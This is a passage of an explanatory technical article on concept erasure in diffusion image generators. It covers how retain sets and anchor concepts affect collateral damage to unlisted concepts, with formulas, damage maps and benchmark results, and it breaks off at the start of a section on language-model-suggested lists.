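# Choosing which concepts to protect when erasing a concept from an image generator, and whether the protection reaches concepts left off the list

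## What concept erasure changes and what a retain set does

Concept erasure edits a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as a cartoon character, a living artist's style or nudity. Developers could filter the training data, but then they would have to retrain the whole model. They could also attach a detector to the output, but anyone running an open model can switch it off by changing a few lines of code (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024, *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*). Erasure instead changes the weights of the model itself. However, erasing one concept often makes the model worse at producing others, a loss known as collateral damage.

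Suppose the developer wants to remove Snoopy, the target concept. The edited model still has to draw something when a user types the name, and the concept that supplies the replacement, perhaps an ordinary dog, is the anchor concept. To limit damage to other concepts, the developer can also give the method a retain set, a list of concepts to leave unchanged, perhaps Mickey Mouse and Hello Kitty. Pikachu is then an unlisted concept, one that should survive even though the method has no instruction about it.

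### How a prompt becomes an image

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, a neural network learns to predict random noise that has been added to pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, subtracts a little, and repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most erasure experiments, does this on a compressed version of the image (the latent), which a decoder then turns into pixels. The notation $\epsilon_\theta(c)$ stands for the noise that a network with weights $\theta$ predicts when the prompt is $c$. It omits the current noisy latent and the step number, which the prediction also depends on.

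The prompt steers each prediction. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, cuts the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding. The embeddings enter the image network through cross-attention layers, and each of these layers has two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, that act on text. Multiplying an embedding by $W_K$ gives a key; multiplying it by $W_V$ gives a value. The half-made image supplies the queries, and the layer computes

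$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values and $d$ is the length of a key. Where the query from some patch of the image matches the key for "Snoopy", that patch takes in more of Snoopy's value. Roughly, keys settle where a word acts in the picture and values settle what it adds there, which is why Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, edit only the value matrices.

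The same cross-attention matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, multiply the embedding of every word in every prompt, so a change that gives Snoopy's embedding a new output also changes the output for any embedding that overlaps with Snoopy's. Concepts share weights beyond cross-attention too. Stable Diffusion learned from billions of captioned images, and according to Bui and colleagues, the concepts are so entangled in its parameters that no part of the weights serves one concept alone.

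### Two families of edit

A retain set matters mainly for erasure methods that alter the model's weights. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) divides these methods into training-based and closed-form editing. Some other systems leave the weights unchanged and either add a removable module or intervene while the image is being generated.

Erasing a concept by fine-tuning requires two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. At each step, both copies receive the same noisy latent. To erase Snoopy, the copy in training gets the prompt "Snoopy" and the frozen copy gets "dog". The update then moves the trained copy's noise prediction towards the frozen copy's. Bui and colleagues run 1,000 such steps.

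The anchor need not be a word. ESD, the method of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), constructs its replacement by arithmetic. With $e$ for the target, $\varnothing$ for an empty prompt and $\theta'$ for the weights in training, the loss that appears in *FlowErase-RL* (2026) is, averaged over noisy latents and steps,

$$\left\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(e)-\Big(\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)-\eta\,[\epsilon_\theta(e)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)]\Big)\right\|^2$$

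The term in square brackets is what the word "Snoopy" adds to a prediction made with no prompt. ESD trains the model to shift its prediction in the opposite direction, with strength $\eta$. No other concept appears in this loss, which is the main criticism of ESD in *CRCE* (2025). According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), two later methods built on ESD, AdvUnlearn and Receler, add a penalty for drifting from the original model on a set of retained concepts.

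The effect of erasure also depends on which weights the training updates. The ESD-x variant updates only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts that prompts name, such as an artist. ESD-u updates the other layers. It works better on nudity, which a prompt can produce without using the word, but it tends to damage other concepts more.

Closed-form editing treats $W_K$ or $W_V$ as a linear map and solves for a new matrix with a formula, much as one fits a regression line, so it needs no training loop. When Li and colleagues removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the closed-form method UCE took 2.1 seconds, while Concept Ablation, a fine-tuning method, took 9,000 seconds. However, Kumar and colleagues find that closed-form edits tend to degrade images when erasure requests are applied one after another. They also note that most evaluations of training-based erasure used diffusion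 models with the older U-Net design, so it is uncertain how far those findings apply to newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX.

### The erase-and-preserve objective

Both families can be written as one trade-off, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, state it in general form: make the model's behaviour on the target resemble its old behaviour on the anchor, and keep its behaviour on other concepts as it was. For fine-tuning with a list, that comes to

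$$\min_{\theta'}\;\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(e)-\epsilon_\theta(a)\|^2+\beta\sum_{r\in R}\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(r)-\epsilon_\theta(r)\|^2$$

Here $e$ is "Snoopy", $a$ is "dog", and each $r$ in the retain set $R$ is either "Mickey" or "Hello Kitty". The first term is the squared gap between the noise that the edited model predicts for "Snoopy" and the noise that the original model predicts for "dog", so it is zero when the two predictions match. The second term measures the gap between the edited and original models' predictions for each $r$ and adds up these gaps. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first, so a large $\beta$ protects Mickey better but removes Snoopy less completely.

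UCE, short for Unified Concept Editing, applies the same idea to a single matrix. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, minimise

$$\min_{W}\;\sum_{e\in E}\|We-W^{\text{old}}a_e\|^2+\sum_{r\in R}\|Wr-W^{\text{old}}r\|^2$$

where the letters now stand for text embeddings, $E$ is the set of targets, and $a_e$ is the anchor for target $e$. In the example, $W^{\text{old}}$ is the original value matrix and $W$ the new one. The first sum asks that the new matrix send "Snoopy" where the old one sent "dog". The second asks that it send "Mickey" and "Hello Kitty" where they went before. For an artist's style the anchor might be "art"; for nudity Gandikota and colleagues use the empty prompt.

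The second sum, which covers the concepts to protect, was new. An earlier closed-form editor, TIME, had only a general penalty on changing the matrix, which treats all directions in embedding space alike. Gandikota and colleagues worried that an edit making doctors female would make teachers female too. Naming the concepts to protect lets users focus the protection on the ones they think matter, and they can adjust its strength. In its comparison runs, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses erase and preserve weights of 1.0 for UCE, but a preserve weight of only 0.1 for RECE, a related method.

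Because the problem is least squares, it has an exact solution, and the solution makes it possible to follow what happens to a concept outside the list. Li and colleagues write out the version that people use in practice, with a weight $\alpha$ on erasing, $\beta$ on preserving, and a small stabilising term $\lambda I$. For one target, the change $\Delta$ to the matrix is

$$\Delta=\alpha\,W^{\text{old}}(a-e)\,e^\top M^{-1},\qquad M=\alpha\,ee^\top+\beta\sum_{r\in R}rr^\top+\lambda I$$

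The edit moves the output for any concept $u$, listed or not, by $\Delta u$, which is the vector $W^{\text{old}}(a-e)$ times the number $\alpha\,e^\top M^{-1}u$. Every concept therefore moves along the same line, the one from Snoopy to dog, but by different amounts. The list affects these amounts only through $M$.

Some made-up embeddings show the effect. Let every embedding have length one, let Mickey, Hello Kitty and Pikachu each have a dot product of 0.6 with Snoopy, and let these three have a dot product of 0.36 with one another. Set $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the values in the comparison runs just mentioned. The shift of each concept, as a share of the full Snoopy-to-dog distance, is then:

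| Concept | No retain set | Mickey and Hello Kitty listed |
|---|---|---|
| Snoopy (target) | 67% | 55% |
| Mickey, Hello Kitty | 40% | 14% |
| Pikachu (unlisted) | 40% | 33% |

Putting the two characters on the retain list reduces the damage to them by almost two thirds. Pikachu, which is not on the list, is also damaged slightly less, but only because the whole erasure is weaker. Pikachu's shift is six tenths of Snoopy's in both columns. In this toy example, Pikachu and Mickey resemble Snoopy equally, and the only difference between them is that Mickey is on the list.

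With real embeddings, a listed concept may or may not share enough with an unlisted one to protect it. The objective's preservation sum covers only the members of $R$, so an edit can score perfectly on it however much it damages an unlisted concept such as Pikachu. The developer can't list every concept either. Bui and colleagues describe optimising over all remaining concepts as excessively computationally demanding, and CLIP's vocabulary alone has 49,408 tokens, which can be combined into many more phrases. The effect of a real edit on concepts left off the list therefore has to be measured.

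UCE does not fully protect even the listed concepts. In the example, Mickey still moves by 14 per cent because least squares balances erasing Snoopy against preserving the retain set. Li and colleagues offer a proof that some error on the retain set always remains. That seems slightly too strong, since a list whose embeddings were all at right angles to Snoopy's would not move at all, but a list of useful neighbours would not meet that condition. Their method confines the edit to the null space, the directions in which the weights can change without altering the output for any retained concept.

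The anchor also affects collateral damage. In the formula, the push on every concept is proportional to $W^{\text{old}}(a-e)$, so an anchor farther from the target produces a larger push. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which covered ten targets and kept the erasure algorithm and its settings fixed, are consistent with this. Anchors unrelated to the target suppressed it more strongly but did the most damage to other concepts, especially those near the target. Anchors that overlapped with the target did less damage but left more of the target behind. Results from two studies that use the same retain set but different anchors are therefore not quite comparable.

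### How researchers measure erasure and damage

The most direct test is to generate images and give them to a classifier. For everyday objects, researchers often use ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ten classes of the Imagenette dataset. For celebrities, Li and colleagues use a face-recognition tool from GIPHY and report accuracy on erased people (lower is better) and on retained people (higher is better). A classifier can miss damage to concepts outside its fixed set of classes, as well as a loss of quality that leaves the object recognisable.

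Bui and colleagues compute two scores from a classifier's output. The erasing success rate, ESR-k, is the share of images made from prompts for erased classes in which the object is not among the classifier's top k predictions. The preserving success rate, PSR-k, is the share of images for the other classes in which the object is among the top k. Because the classifier's first prediction is often wrong even on the original model's images, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a PSR-1 of only 78.0 per cent and an ESR-1 of 22.0 per cent. When the same researchers erased five Imagenette classes at once with UCE, ESR-1 reached 100 per cent and PSR-1 fell to 23.4 per cent. Gandikota and colleagues, however, erased one class at a time with no retain set and measured an average accuracy of 79.8 per cent on the other nine, slightly above the original model. The two tests erased different numbers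 of classes at once, and a preservation figure is hard to interpret without that number.

The CLIP score covers far more concepts, because it measures how closely CLIP's embedding of an image matches its embedding of the prompt, and a prompt can name anything. Bui and colleagues measure the damage to a concept by generating 200 images of it with the original model and 200 with the edited one, starting from the same noise, and calculating how far the average score drops. The score can miss detail. In tests by Li and colleagues, erasing Snoopy with RECE left the CLIP score for Mickey at 26.62, the same as the original model's, although another measure showed that the images had changed. The score is also less reliable for nudity, because CLIP's training data excluded such material.

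A lower CLIP score for the erased concept does not always mean a better erasure. RECE lowered Snoopy's score to 18.38, compared with 23.50 for the method of Li and colleagues, partly by replacing the character with an empty landscape. Human raters judged the target gone about equally often with both methods (98.8 and 98.5 per cent) in images for Snoopy and two other erased characters.

The other measure in the Mickey example was FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. It compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in a recognition network, and a lower number means that the sets are more alike. Everything depends on what the second set is. Gandikota and colleagues report FID after nudity erasure both ways, using captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs:

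| Model | FID against real photographs | FID against the original model's images |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 14.49 | – |
| ESD-u | 14.16 | 3.73 |
| ESD-x | 14.45 | 2.33 |
| UCE | 14.84 | 1.82 |

The ranking reverses when the reference images change. ESD-u scores better than the model it started from when FID is measured against photographs, but it shows the most change when FID is measured against the original model's own images. The second comparison is usually the relevant one for collateral damage, since the aim is to leave other concepts as they were. But FID with either reference can miss whether a given image matches its prompt, and against the original model's images it also counts harmless changes, such as a different background behind an intact Hello Kitty.

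## Finding out which concepts an erasure damages

A developer can find out which concepts need protection by erasing the target with no retain set and then measuring which other concepts got worse. Bui and colleagues did this in their 2024 study of adversarial preservation. They measured the damage to each concept as the drop in its CLIP score, averaged over 200 images.

Erasing "nudity" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 badly damaged "naked", "women", "men" and "person", but did very little damage to "bamboo" or "garbage truck". Erasing "garbage truck" damaged "boat", "car" and "bus" but barely affected "women" or "naked". When erasing nudity, losing "naked" is presumably part of the purpose, but losing "women" is not. Someone erasing garbage trucks might well have listed cars and buses for protection without thinking of boats.

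Many erasure methods protect only a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or the empty prompt, in the hope that this will preserve everything else. In both experiments, the outputs for these prompts barely changed. The same researchers then erased "nudity" and compared the two models' outputs for every token in the CLIP vocabulary. The effect varied widely, with "women" and "men" among the more sensitive tokens and many neutral concepts in the middle. That middle position is hard to interpret because the vocabulary includes many punctuation marks and other nonsensical tokens. Still, if an edit barely changes the output for "a photo", penalizing changes to that output will have little effect.

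Bui and colleagues found that protecting a concept damaged by the erasure preserved the quality of other concepts better than protecting the empty prompt. This held when they erased "garbage truck" again while protecting "road", and when they erased "nudity" while protecting "person". An algorithm that searches for the most sensitive concept during training did better still.

At 200 images per concept, measuring the damage across CLIP's vocabulary alone would require nearly ten million images from each model, so detailed measurements have to cover far fewer concepts.

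### The NetFive map

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, made such a map for NetFive, their set of 25 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They started from five classes, generated 500 images of each with the unedited model, and ran the ResNet-50 classifier on the images. For each starting class, they then chose four companions from the classes that appeared most often among the classifier's ten best guesses. The table shows how many of the 500 images had each companion among those ten guesses.

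| Group | Starting class | Companions |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | English springer | Clumber spaniel (315), English setter (160), Blenheim spaniel (45), Border collie (39) |
| Vehicles | Garbage truck | Moving van (244), fire engine (188), ambulance (97), school bus (33) |
| Instruments | French horn | Bassoon (327), trombone (210), oboe (199), saxophone (38) |
| Buildings | Church | Monastery (445), bell cote (274), dome (134), library (17) |
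| Equipment | Cassette player | Polaroid camera (78), loudspeaker (51), typewriter keyboard (19), projector (9) |

Next, the researchers erased one concept at a time, with the empty prompt as the anchor, and generated 500 images of every NetFive class with each edited model. A class's score was the share of its images for which the correct label was among ResNet-50's top five predictions. They measured damage as the drop in this score. The results form a map with a row for each erased concept and a column for each class. The researchers also added rows for four targets outside the set: "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh", "gun" and "nudity".

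The damage was mostly limited to closely related concepts. Erasing the English springer reduced its score to zero and sharply lowered the scores of the other four dogs, while the scores of almost all the vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment stayed about the same. Erasing the four additional targets, which have no close relatives in NetFive, also had little effect on most of the classes. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) offer a possible reason in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*. Some training-free methods remove the part of each cross-attention value that lies along the target's direction, and that direction mixes features specific to the target with visual structure it shares with other concepts. Erasing the springer would then also remove some of the features that spaniels share. Their argument is about one family of methods, though the effect they describe resembles what happened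 to Pikachu in the worked example above.

The damage was also asymmetric: erasing A can hurt B more than erasing B hurts A. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so no threshold on it can predict the damage in both. The closed-form solution gives one reason to expect asymmetry, since the size of the push depends on the distance between the target and its anchor, which differs from target to target. The damaged concept's robustness must matter too, as two of the NetFive classes show.

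Scores for "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure on a church roof that holds bells) fell whatever the researchers erased, whether a dog breed or Taylor Swift. The original model scored only about 60 per cent on these two classes, compared with nearly 100 per cent on the others, and one of its failed oboe images shows a man with no oboe. When the researchers counted only the classifier's first guess, every erasure lowered the "oboe" score by more than 30 percentage points. With 500 images from each model, sampling error on such a difference is only about three points, too small to explain the drop.

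Bui and colleagues do not test an explanation for why erasing a dog would damage an oboe, but a simple one fits their results. The model may draw a school bus so reliably that it stays recognisable after a small disturbance to the weights, while the same disturbance makes an oboe, already a borderline case, unrecognisable. On this account, every erasure does a little damage to every concept, and the damage becomes visible in the concepts the model already draws poorly. Their other measurements, which include the classifier's average confidence, do detect a weak effect on distant classes that the top-five score misses.

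The whole pattern recurred on Stable Diffusion 2.1, except that the weak classes there were "bell cote" and "projector". Which concepts are weak therefore seems to depend on the model, so a list of fragile concepts for one version can't simply be reused for the next.

### Looking for weakly learned concepts

Similarity is a good guide to damage near the target. A developer who erases the English springer can test the most similar dog breeds first. But no sensible measure of similarity would lead from a springer to an oboe, so weakly learned concepts need a separate search. The developer generates images of every concept in the candidate pool with the unedited model and marks the ones it draws badly. This search doesn't depend on the target, so it only has to be done once, and the marked concepts are candidates for every retain set built for that model. Protection can at best keep them at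 their original level, which for the oboe is about 60 per cent.

The evidence for this second risk is limited to two weak classes on each model, one of which was the same on both. A larger experiment in the NetFive study gives some reason for caution. Bui and colleagues erased all 25 classes at once and tested 75 others, including 25 that resembled the erased ones and 50 that did not. The table shows some of the top-five scores for ESD, the fine-tuning method that steers away from the target. Each row is an average over five classes.

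| Classes tested | Original model | After erasing 25 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Similar: dogs and dog-like animals | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| Similar: instruments | 98.8% | 33.4% |
| Similar: devices | 92.0% | 21.6% |
| Unrelated: mammals | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Unrelated: furniture | 96.8% | 64.6% |
| Unrelated: insects | 78.6% | 66.4% |

Insects had the lowest starting score but lost 12 points, while furniture lost 32. The average over five classes could hide a large loss for one insect, but in these results a low starting score does not predict how much a concept will lose, though it is still a reason to test that concept.

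Similarity doesn't predict the damage precisely in this experiment either. The Chihuahua, the red fox and the other classes in their group survived the removal of five dog breeds almost intact, while the guitar, the cello and the other remaining instruments mostly disappeared. On average, the similar classes fell from 98 to 61 per cent and the unrelated ones from 96 to 78. The damage was still worse near the targets, but it was no longer local as it was in the one-target map. UCE, the closed-form editor, did far worse, scoring zero or close to it in every category. A developer who plans to erase many concepts should therefore measure the damage from the combined edit, since 25 separate maps might each show little damage.

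### A new anchor needs a new map

All the one-target results so far used the empty prompt as the anchor. To see how much the choice of anchor mattered, Bui and colleagues took one target from each NetFive group and erased it seven times, with a different anchor each time: a synonym, two close relatives, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

Synonyms did the least damage to other classes but were also the worst at removing the target, as one would expect when "garbage truck" is mapped to "waste collection vehicle". Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Mapping a target to a broader category, such as "English springer" to "dog", still harmed the other dogs, and some of the broader anchors erased their targets slightly less well. Apart from synonyms, close relatives such as "Clumber spaniel" for the springer or "moving van" for the garbage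 truck preserved other classes best in all five groups.

The anchor experiments by Zhang and colleagues point the same way. Their preferred anchor is what they call a sibling exclusive concept, meaning one that belongs to the same parent category as the target but lacks the target's defining attributes. To compare anchors they used a score of the form

$$\min\left(\frac{S}{\tau},1\right)\times(1-D)$$

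where $S$ is how strongly the edit suppresses the target, $\tau$ is the level of suppression that counts as enough, and $D$ is the combined damage to other concepts. Sibling anchors had the highest average over ten targets. The score gives no credit for suppression beyond $\tau$, so it suits a developer who wants the target gone with as little damage as possible. One who fears determined attempts to recover the target might prefer a harsher anchor. It is also the researchers' own score, used to support their own method, although the NetFive results had already favoured close relatives.

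Zhang and colleagues also found that some kinds of target depend on the anchor more than others. They copied single cross-attention layers from an edited model into the original and recorded how much each one weakened the target. For celebrities, a few layers caused most of the weakening, while for artists' styles and everyday objects the effect was spread more widely across the layers. Celebrities were also easier to erase whichever anchor the researchers used. But this result concerns how completely the target disappears, so it doesn't show that a damage map for a celebrity would stay the same under a new anchor.

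If a developer maps the damage with the empty prompt as the anchor and then switches to "Clumber spaniel", the old map will probably exaggerate the harm to other dogs, and a retain set based on it will include breeds that no longer need protection. In NetFive, the strong damage stayed close to the target with all seven anchors, and "oboe" and "bell cote" were damaged every time. The developer can therefore keep the results of the search for weakly learned concepts, but needs to measure the target's neighbours again.

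### How far to trust the maps

Twenty-five classes is a very small sample, and the choice of classes affects how local the damage looks. NetFive consists of five tight groups that are far apart, so most pairs of concepts in the grid are either closely related or unrelated. The grid therefore can't show how damage fades with distance.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) fills some of this gap with a larger benchmark. It combines 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", and tests six erasure methods with four images per prompt. As in NetFive, concepts closer to the target were damaged more. But the average score across all the concepts that should have survived also fell, from 92 per cent with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 67 per cent with UCE and between 53 and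 58 per cent with the other five methods. This damage is much broader than the NetFive grid suggests. The difference may come partly from the prompts, since a small red wooden car is harder to draw than a car, and a weakened model might fail on harder prompts first.

The NetFive study could not check whether erasure damaged concepts such as living artists or cartoon characters, because ResNet-50 recognises only the thousand ImageNet classes. Counting only the classifier's first guess can also mislead. In the study, the original model's images of a cassette player had a top-five score of 96.6 per cent but a top-one score of 5.4 per cent. A developer who used only the top-one score would wrongly conclude that the model can hardly draw a cassette player and add it to the list of weak concepts.

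A class label also misses damage that leaves the object in place. Saha and colleagues asked their edited models for pairs of objects, giving the erased object an attribute. After they erased "bench", a request for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird, which a classifier would count as a preserved bird. The original model put the attribute on the wrong object in 35 per cent of images, and the edited models did so in 52 to 61 per cent, depending on the erasure method. Saha and colleagues checked for such errors with CLIP and three models that answer questions about images. Question-answering models can test for almost anything that can be put into words, and these three agreed with CLIP to within three points on whether a preserved object was present.

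Some concepts are related to the target in ways that a classifier's confusions would not reveal. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of over 100 concepts that covers several kinds of relation. Some related concepts look alike. After various methods erased "koala", the edited models could no longer draw a tree kangaroo accurately. Others are pairs that people mention together, such as the sun and the moon. For these pairs, accuracy on the partner that should have survived was 88.5 per cent with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 86.1 per cent after erasure with UCE, and 57.5 per cent after erasure with Receler, a fine-tuning method that uses adversarial prompts. Accuracy was lower for painters with a style similar to the erased one, starting at 69.0 per cent and falling to between 22.8 and 61.0 per cent. Some of these erasures included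 protection, because the researchers kept each method's default retain set where it had one.

However, this benchmark is no use for finding weakly learned concepts. Amara and colleagues had people check every candidate and removed those that image generators consistently struggled to draw, which would have excluded the oboe. Removing them is sensible for a clean test of erasure.

How a method represents its target may also affect which concepts it damages. Some newer methods erase using reference pictures as well as words, and *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that they may suppress unrelated concepts that share a shape or pose with the target. A developer using such a method should test concepts that look like the target as well as those with similar names.

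The biggest gap is that nobody seems to have published a grid like NetFive for Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX, a recent open generator built on a transformer. Every map described here comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1, which all use the older U-Net design. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) still describes version 1.4 as the most widely used model in erasure studies. It extends its tests to FLUX, but its two standard tests cover only the usual ten ImageNet classes and five famous painters.

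There is evidence that erasure still damages neighbouring concepts in these newer systems, which don't use a U-Net. In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) erased celebrities from them and checked whether the models could still draw other celebrities. In the comparison most favourable to their method, it retained 74.67 per cent of the others on average, while the previous leading method, EraseFlow, retained 16.67 per cent. The amount of damage therefore varies greatly with the method. The comparison doesn't show which concepts FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5 has learned weakly. That set changed even between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, so a developer working with either of the newer systems would have to measure it again.

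## Fixed lists: neutral prompts, random captions, hand-written names and language-model suggestions

Measuring damage concept by concept takes a lot of computation, and many erasure methods skip it. They fix the retain set before the edit begins and don't revise it, whatever the edit damages. These lists take little or no effort to make, so their usefulness depends on how many of the concepts harmed by the erasure they include.

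### Neutral prompts

The easiest list to write has a single entry, either the empty prompt or a phrase such as "a photo", and requires no knowledge of the target. Bui and colleagues name TIME and UCE as methods that protect such a neutral prompt. However, TIME has no retain set, and Gandikota and colleagues protected other artists by name when they erased artists with UCE.

It is reasonable to protect the empty prompt because an edit that changed the model's noise prediction for it would change every image. At each step, Stable Diffusion normally makes one noise prediction with the user's prompt and one with the empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between them. But in the damage tests described above, erasure hardly changed the empty-prompt prediction anyway.

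The closed-form solution shows why protecting it does so little for anything else. Suppose that every retained embedding is at right angles to the target's embedding $e$, which has length one. Then

$$Me=(\alpha+\lambda)\,e$$

whatever is on the list, because each term $rr^\top e$ is zero. The shift of any other concept $u$ depends on the list only through $e^\top M^{-1}u$, which now equals $e^\top u/(\alpha+\lambda)$, exactly as it would with no list at all. Real CLIP embeddings are not at right angles to one another, but the less a retained prompt shares with the target, the closer the edit comes to this case.

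This fits the earlier comparison, in which protecting "road" while erasing "garbage truck", or "person" while erasing "nudity", worked better than protecting a neutral prompt. The algebra doesn't strictly apply to those edits, though, because Bui and colleagues made them by fine-tuning.

Still, the comparison found one winning word for each of two targets, and the researchers chose the words after seeing what an earlier erasure had damaged. It doesn't show that a developer without that information would choose well. Someone listing things that resemble a garbage truck could easily leave out "road", since it isn't a vehicle.

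### Random captions and class names

A developer who doesn't trust their own judgement can sample the list at random instead. COCO, the collection of everyday photographs mentioned earlier, has several captions for each picture, and drawing a thousand of them takes seconds. The captions are whole sentences, so they protect words alongside other words, as people use them in prompts.

Random COCO captions mostly cover things that people often photograph. They frequently mention people, cars, buses and boats, which are among the 80 types of object that COCO labels, but they seldom name an artist, a cartoon character or a less common object such as an oboe. A random caption may also mention the target, and the edit would then have to change and preserve the same concept. The developer should therefore search the sampled captions for the target's name and its synonyms before using them.

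Such lists are also hard to judge because COCO captions are the standard prompts for measuring collateral damage, used by Gandikota and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and many others. If a method protects some COCO captions and is then tested on others, the test uses the same kind of sentence it was told to protect, so a good score is no evidence that artists are protected too.

Class names give a broader vocabulary. The developer puts each of the thousand ImageNet classes into a template such as "a photo of an oboe" and asks a language model to remove the ones related to the target. This takes one round of queries. Some filter is necessary because the pool can contain the target itself (garbage truck is an ImageNet class), but it is hard to decide how strict the filter should be. If the target is garbage truck, a strict filter also removes moving van and ambulance, which are the concepts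 most likely to be damaged by the erasure, while a lenient one may let through the target under another name. ImageNet also contains no celebrities, painters' styles or cartoon characters, so the list cannot include them.

### Lists written by hand

When the target is an artist, the natural list is other artists. Gandikota and colleagues worked with 1,000 artists whose styles Stable Diffusion can imitate: they erased some number $n$ of them with UCE and put all the remaining $1000-n$ on the retain list. This costs almost no computing, since each extra name only adds a term to a sum, and the human effort goes into compiling the names. They checked general image quality on COCO captions:

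| Artists erased | Artists on the retain list | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

Image quality holds for up to 100 erasures but has collapsed by 500. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep working, even with a preservation term. But the retain list shrinks as more artists are erased and is empty in the last row, so the table can't separate the effect of erasing more artists from the effect of protecting fewer.

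Gandikota and colleagues also report that protecting some artists greatly reduced interference with held-out artists, whom they had neither erased nor listed. This suggests that a list may protect more than its entries. However, their plot compares UCE with other erasure methods, so part of the advantage may come from the editing method rather than the list.

Studies often reuse an earlier study's list of celebrities. *MACE* (2024) presents a method that can remove a celebrity's face and an artist's style in a single edit. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, describes the method as built for erasing large sets of concepts at once. Zhang and colleagues followed *MACE*'s division of 200 celebrities into 100 to erase and 100 to retain. Reusing a list makes studies comparable, but it also means that nobody rechecks whether the names were well chosen.

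The same study's list of artists to protect is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues took 200 styles from a public database and divided them into a group to erase and a group to retain. Every retained name begins with A, from A.J. Casson to Alex Garant, and the names to erase run from Brent Heighton to Clemens Ascher. Claude Monet is in the group to erase. Erasing him might well damage the styles of Renoir and Degas, but neither is on the retained list. The list is adequate for comparing two algorithms, but a developer who copied it would protect only artists whose names begin with A.

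Hand-written lists leave out concepts their writers didn't think of. They also tend to stay inside one category, so a list of painters does not help protect buses. The risk to unlisted concepts depends on the edit. It would have been small in the one-target damage map, except for weakly learned concepts, but it was not small after the combined erasure of 25 classes.

### Random points in embedding space

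In the closed-form objective, each entry in the retain set is only a vector, so the set doesn't have to consist of words. A developer can generate random vectors and design the edit to leave the model's output for them unchanged.

An earlier method, SPM, used geometry in a related way. *RealEra* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) describes it as training a small add-on module for each target and weighting the preservation penalty by semantic similarity. *RealEra* also tests SPM on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. After SPM erased one class, accuracy on the other nine was 98.59 per cent, against 98.63 for the original model. But CLIP still recognised the target class in 76.59 per cent of images, so SPM had erased very little, which makes the other classes easier to preserve.

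RealEra addresses the opposite problem, in which erasure misses concepts closely related to the target. After other methods had erased "airplane", a prompt naming the Antonov An-225 still produced one. RealEra therefore erases a region around the target. It adds an offset of random direction and length to the target's embedding and keeps the resulting point if it is close enough to the target in both distance and cosine similarity. The edit then maps these points to the neighbourhood of the anchor. This prevents the Antonov prompt from producing an airplane, but it also alters unrelated concepts.

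To limit that harm, Liu and colleagues add what they call beyond-concept regularisation. They sample more points in the same way, this time outside the region, and require the edited model to treat them as the original did. The points enter the objective exactly where UCE puts its retained concepts, with a weight of 0.1. A fine-tuning stage follows and draws fresh points as it goes. Liu and colleagues tested the parts one at a time while erasing "automobile":

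| Version | Accuracy on the other nine classes | Synonyms of "automobile" still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.95% | 92.65% |
| Closed-form edit | 98.85% | 22.68% |
| With fine-tuning added | 98.87% | 22.20% |
| With nearby points erased | 88.21% | 3.18% |
| With distant points protected | 97.54% | 4.82% |

Erasing the region lowers scores on the other classes by more than ten points, and protecting distant points raises them again by nine. The final version is still slightly worse for the other classes than the plain closed-form edit. So the random points repair damage that RealEra introduced by erasing a whole region. This is useful, but the experiment doesn't compare them with a named list of the same size. The test set is also easy, because only "truck" among the nine other classes is really close to an automobile, and most of the rest are animals.

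The appeal of random points is that they cost nothing and depend on nobody's idea of what matters. The drawback is that they depend on nobody's idea of what matters. The embedding space has hundreds of dimensions, so a random point has practically no chance of landing near "boat" in particular, and a developer can't read the list to see what is missing. Each point is also the target's own embedding plus an offset, so holding it still partly resists the erasure. That may be why Liu and colleagues found that adding more distant points helped unrelated classes while weakening the erasure of synonyms. (The noise in the SPEED method is a different device, since it surrounds concepts already on the list.)

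### Asking a language model

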